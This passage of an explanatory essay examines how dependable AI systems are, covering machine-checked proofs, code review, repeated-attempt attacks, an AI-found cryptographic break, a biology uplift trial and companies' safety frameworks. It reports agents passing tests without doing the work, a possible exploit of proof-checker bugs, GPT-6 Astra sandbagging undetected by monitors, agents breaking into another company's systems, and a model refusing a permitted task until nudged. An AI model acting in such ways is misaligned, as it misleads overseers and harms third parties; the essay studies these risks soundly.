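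A new model is usually better on average, but it may be worse at the one task a company cares about. Keeping the old model, if the developer still offers it, avoids this risk but gives up the improvement. Waymo faced a similar choice with its new car and sensors, and its reported disengagements rose sharply in the year it introduced them.

### When checking is cheap

An unreliable source of results can become dependable if somebody checks every result and discards the bad ones. Transistor makers did this from the beginning. The most impressive example in AI comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.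 A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it.

Nobody had to do so. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after its users had confirmed four things:

1. The Lean version of the hypothesis has the right meaning. Experts had vetted it for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics.
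2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own computers.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the vetted one, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to several checkers that different people had written.

Checking the proof by computer was also quick. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80.

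A checker can have faults too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to. The precaution is to run several independent checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote the fastest of Sutherland's checkers, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

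The strictness of the check matters even more than the quality of the source. Let p be the chance that a result is right, and f the chance that the check accepts a wrong one. If the check accepts every right result, then

share of accepted results that are wrong = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Chance that a result is right | Chance that the check accepts a wrong result | Accepted results that are wrong |
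|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 91 |
| 90% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 19 |

A model that is right once in a hundred attempts but is checked very strictly is more trustworthy than one that is right nine times in ten and is checked carelessly. The first model needs about a hundred attempts for each good result. A dependable pair of model and checker will rarely deliver something false, but it may deliver nothing, because a check can't help if the model never succeeds.

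A proof is also easier to guarantee than a chip. A valid proof stays valid, but an n-channel transistor could pass its factory test and fail after a few months because its ions had moved. Everyone can also use the same proof, while a factory has to make a good chip for every customer. If only one chip in a hundred works, its price has to cover the cost of making the other 99.

Engineers can run the same kind of check on some software. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses the language for Cedar, its system for deciding who may do what. Engineers write an exact model of the system, prove that the model has certain security properties, and then test whether the real code behaves like the model. This works because they can state precisely what the system should do.

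Most paid work has no formal statement of success that a computer can check. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a research article worth publishing, so Epoch AI's staff had to judge the models' articles by hand. The results of medical advice and hiring decisions appear months later, if at all. An agent that pays a bill or deletes a file needs a check before it acts, because a later check may come too late. Ordinary software tests are quick but incomplete, and METR's reviewers found that agents can pass them without doing the job properly.

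For problems like the Riemann hypothesis, the delay between a first success and dependable use is therefore close to zero. The model's failure rate still determines the cost, but the user doesn't have to wait for the failure rate to fall.

### Using AI before it is dependable

A person can check AI's work where software can't. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper* that tools of this kind get a reliability "discount" because somebody reviews the output. RCA's early n-channel transistors got a similar discount, since the designer of an amplifier could adjust the circuit to suit them. But nobody can step in each time a transistor in a logic chip fails to switch off. Because people can review the code AI writes, companies adopted it for coding long before it could work alone, though the reviewing takes up employees' time.

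He and colleagues measured that cost. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked its engineers to double their pull requests within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting it.) The monthly number per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46 percent. The rest of the increase was company-wide, and they couldn't tell how much of it was also due to AI.

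The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had twice as many to handle. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review grew from 19 to 84 percent of changes. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that the lighter review did no great harm. However, people undo a change only when they notice a serious problem, and much of the code was still new when the study ended.

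Automated review doesn't necessarily relieve reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI to review code had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't. This comparison may understate AI's benefit, because the most overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try it.

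An increase in code also leads to a smaller increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. With the full range of AI tools, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 percent more commits, which are saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app stores studied, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them.

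The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. In a simplified version of their model, with one human step that matters as much as the code, output is

(½ A⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

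where A is the amount of code and H the human effort, and both equal 1 before AI. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent, because reviewers can't keep up.

Their data cover public projects and app stores, so they miss the software that companies write for themselves. The data also end in early 2026, and AI use has grown very quickly since then. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, though such counts don't measure how much usable software resulted. The small rise in releases also doesn't prove that AI's code is unreliable, because developers may have lacked time to launch more products, or lacked ideas that anyone wanted.

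Early use should shorten the wait for unsupervised use, because it exposes failures that developers can then fix, but only if somebody notices and reports them. When reviewers approve more changes without comment, they may let through the failures developers could have learned most from.

### Can AI shorten its own delay?

AI models now write code and run some experiments for the companies that develop them. Computers also helped with MOS research, as when Grove used one for the electrical analysis at Fairchild, but the transistors he was studying did nothing to speed up the work.

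The AI Futures Project argues that this will greatly speed up progress. In November 2026 all its forecasters expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If that speedup applied everywhere, it would halve the 33-month delay between 50 and 99 percent success.

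The counterargument is that faster research leaves more to test. If AI proposes changes faster than people can evaluate them, untested changes pile up, and progress is limited by testing rather than by a shortage of ideas.

AI developers may already be under this pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For changes with no detectable AI use, the figure was 46 percent. Better code might need fewer comments, but the similar fall in the second group suggests that reviewers were also paying less attention, or that the study failed to detect a lot of AI-written code.

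The time saved by speeding up research depends on how much of the delay is testing. Suppose the 33 months are half research and half testing that can't go faster. Doubling the speed of research then cuts the delay to 25 months, and a tenfold increase cuts it to 18. If testing takes only a tenth of the time, the tenfold increase cuts the delay to about 6 months.

For AI that writes proofs or plays games, testing probably takes little of the time, because software can score thousands of attempts at once. Testing takes a larger share when people have to judge the results, and a still larger one when failures take months to show. Rabanser and colleagues also expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, and they want 99.9 to 99.999 percent success before AI works alone where mistakes have very serious consequences. To show 99.999 percent success with the same 95 percent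 confidence, an evaluator needs about 300,000 successes in a row. If a person spent five minutes judging each one, the work would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years full-time, and could have to be repeated for a new model.

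## When a capability matters before it is dependable

A process that makes one working transistor in fifty is useless to a chipmaker, but an AI model that succeeds at one break-in in fifty may be good enough for a criminal, who can keep trying and has to get in only once. The long wait for 99 percent reliability therefore gives little protection against uses like that.

### How repeated attempts add up

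An attacker who needs only one success cares about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of success, pass@200 is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. By the same reasoning, if a safeguard works 99 percent of the time, the chance that it works 1,000 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

| Attempts or uses | At least one success, at 2% per attempt | At least one failure of a 99% safeguard |
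|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% |
| 1,000 | over 99.999% | 99.996% |

For a safeguard to have a 95 percent chance of working 1,000 times in a row, it can fail no more than about once in 20,000 uses.

If a model breaks a target in 2 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then 200 attempts have about a 98 percent chance of at least one success. But suppose the 2 percent is an average over many targets, and the model can always break one target in fifty and never the other 49. Then 200 attempts on a single target have the same 2 percent chance of success as one attempt. An attacker who doesn't care which target falls can try 200 different ones, and still has about a 98 percent chance of breaking at least one.

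The consequences of failure also have to be small. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of getting the attacker arrested, the attacker succeeds before being arrested only two times in seven, even with unlimited patience. And the attacker has to recognize success. Anyone can check a stolen password by trying it, but one sound mathematical argument among fifty plausible ones is little use to somebody who can't tell which it is.

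Defenders can use the same unreliable model to look for flaws, but their job is harder because they need to find all of them. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each run of the model has a 2 percent chance of finding any particular one. After 20 runs, an attacker has a 98 percent chance of having found at least one flaw. A defender who makes 20 runs has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of having found all ten, and needs about 260 runs to raise that to 95 percent. But the defender has time, since a company can make those runs before it releases the program.

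### An attack found in 60 hours

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message or published a program. Its designers, some of them at Leiden University, meant it to withstand future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review.

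Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Claude Mythos Preview found it while working with one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. For the smallest keys, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

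The practical damage was small. The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that the public demonstration works only on the smallest keys and that breaking the larger ones remains impractical. No live product used HAWK. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

This project resembles the case of an attacker who can try many times and needs only one success. Failed ideas used computing time but alerted nobody. The researcher could easily recognize success by running the attack on a key and checking whether it recovered the key. The attempts weren't strictly independent, since several copies of the model exchanged messages, but repetition still helped, because one copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible and another found a way to make it work.

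Anthropic doesn't give a success rate for projects like this. If it were one in fifty, each success would cost $5 million on average, which is too much for most criminals and very little for a government. The model also has to succeed only once, because the resulting attack is an ordinary program that people can run without the model.

Success was hard to recognize in a second case, where Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack is far too slow for anyone to run in full, so people had to check the reasoning. The model took a week to find the improvement, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If only one such proposal in fifty were correct, the pair would need about four years to check all fifty.

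### Novices in a real laboratory

AI models have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory biology, which raises the fear that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI. That group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers turned off. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged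 the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant effect therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect.

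The AI group showed signs of a modest benefit. Sixty-nine percent of them succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, compared with 55 percent of the others. They also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so a large effect is unlikely but a useful one is quite possible.

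Several things may have held the participants back. Models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, which a beginner may not recognize as wrong. Forty percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something with your hands.

An attacker can't easily rely on repeated attempts here. Mistakes take days to show up, and beginners can't easily tell what went wrong. If a full attempt takes eight weeks, one person would need about 31 years to make 200 of them. Many people could try at once, but each would need a laboratory.

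The trial ended in August 2025, and its results are already old. GPT-5 was available for only about the last two weeks. Since then, the length of software task that the best models can complete half the time has grown from about two hours to about a working week, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Later models probably make fewer of the mistakes that participants ran into. But in Google's tests of easy questions, the newest models still do worst at visual perception, and laboratory work depends heavily on eyes and hands. The gap between written tests and the laboratory has probably narrowed, but we can't determine from this trial by how much.

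Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. It may understate what skilled users could do with better tools. It may also overstate what a beginner could do alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

### Why safety tests look for a model's best performance

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and list the safeguards a model needs once it crosses them. The examples below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still treats as its foundation, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

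| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give beginners meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems | Safeguards during development as well |
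| Anthropic, known types of chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | Filters, access controls and security for the model's weights |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Much stronger security, monitoring of AI development, and outside review |

A first demonstration alone would not meet any of these thresholds. A model that once found one flaw in one browser would not meet OpenAI's Critical definition, which requires success against "many" systems. Anthropic's research threshold comes close to requiring dependability, since a company can't replace its researchers with a model that works only occasionally. The two weapons thresholds are lower because they require only that the model help a person, who can keep trying and throw away the failures.

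Testers look for the best a model can do rather than its average performance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies cover capability elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or training to draw out a model's full ability. Attackers can try many times and keep their best result, so an average would understate what they can achieve.

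Ordinary testing can also miss an ability completely. In the AES project, Mythos Preview at first refused to work on the problem because it considered progress impossible. A tester who stopped there would have recorded that it lacked the ability. Anthropic's researcher sent a few short messages telling it to aim higher, and within days it had found the improved attack.

A model might hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework requires testers either to find a method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. In OpenAI's alignment tests, it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

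One objection is that an expert's best results with a model overstate the danger from everyone else. The biology trial supports this, since strong scores on written tests didn't give beginners a clear advantage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, adds that misuse through a company's own service is relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw those.

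The same review argues that OpenAI's thresholds could understate the risk. A model meets the lower cybersecurity threshold only if it can automate attacks, but it might make human hackers far more effective well before it could replace them. The review also quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that any single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

Other critics worry about who decides. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the company's latest changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if its safeguards weren't ready. Its current policy commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead. Anthropic argues that if careful companies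 stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may be true, but the change makes the consequences of crossing a threshold less certain.

### Acting before the evidence is in

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached its framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had only preliminary results, but it paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

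OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI was already dealing with an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into another company's systems. Monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

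Stronger evidence came over the next few weeks. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on September 1 that the model met the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with new safeguards, less than four weeks after the first warning.

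Those safeguards may not be dependable. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would need 34 of them for a 95 percent chance of getting help, up from 6. That is a big improvement, but refusals would still be far too weak as the only defense.

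OpenAI also uses other layers, including classifiers that look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. A second layer that caught 99 percent of what got past the first would raise the number of attempts needed from 34 to about 3,500, unless the same trick got past both. The company also applies stricter rules to suspicious accounts and tries to disrupt attackers it detects. These measures may do more than another layer of refusals, because a failed attempt can lead to restrictions that make further attempts harder.

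OpenAI has since gone further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety evidence before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The proposal would move part of the burden of proof to the start of development, when a dangerous ability may be only a possibility.

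### What can wait and what can't

A precaution is worth taking when its cost is less than the loss it prevents multiplied by the probability that the danger is real. Suppose a delay costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion. The delay makes sense if the probability is above 1 percent, and a single convincing demonstration should usually be enough to justify it. If the delay costs $500 million, the probability has to be above 50 percent, so it may be better to run practical tests first.

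By this reasoning, people should act on a first demonstration when attempts are cheap and one success can do serious harm. Withdrawing HAWK caused little disruption because nobody had deployed it. People can also immediately start warning those at risk, limiting access to the model, protecting its weights and working on safeguards that will take months to build. Most of these steps are easy to reverse if the demonstration proves less significant than it seemed.

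Users should wait for evidence that an AI system is dependable before trusting it. This applies to letting an agent make payments without approval, removing the human reviewer of important code, and relying on one AI safeguard to stop every attack. In each case the user bears the consequences of every failure, as the chipmaker did, and one impressive success is little evidence of how often the system will fail.

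Removing a precaution is also a decision to trust the system, so it requires the same kind of evidence. The biology trial gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models made novices much more dangerous. But it provides little support for removing the biology safeguards from a model released in late 2026, because it couldn't rule out a doubling of the completion rate even for the models it tested.
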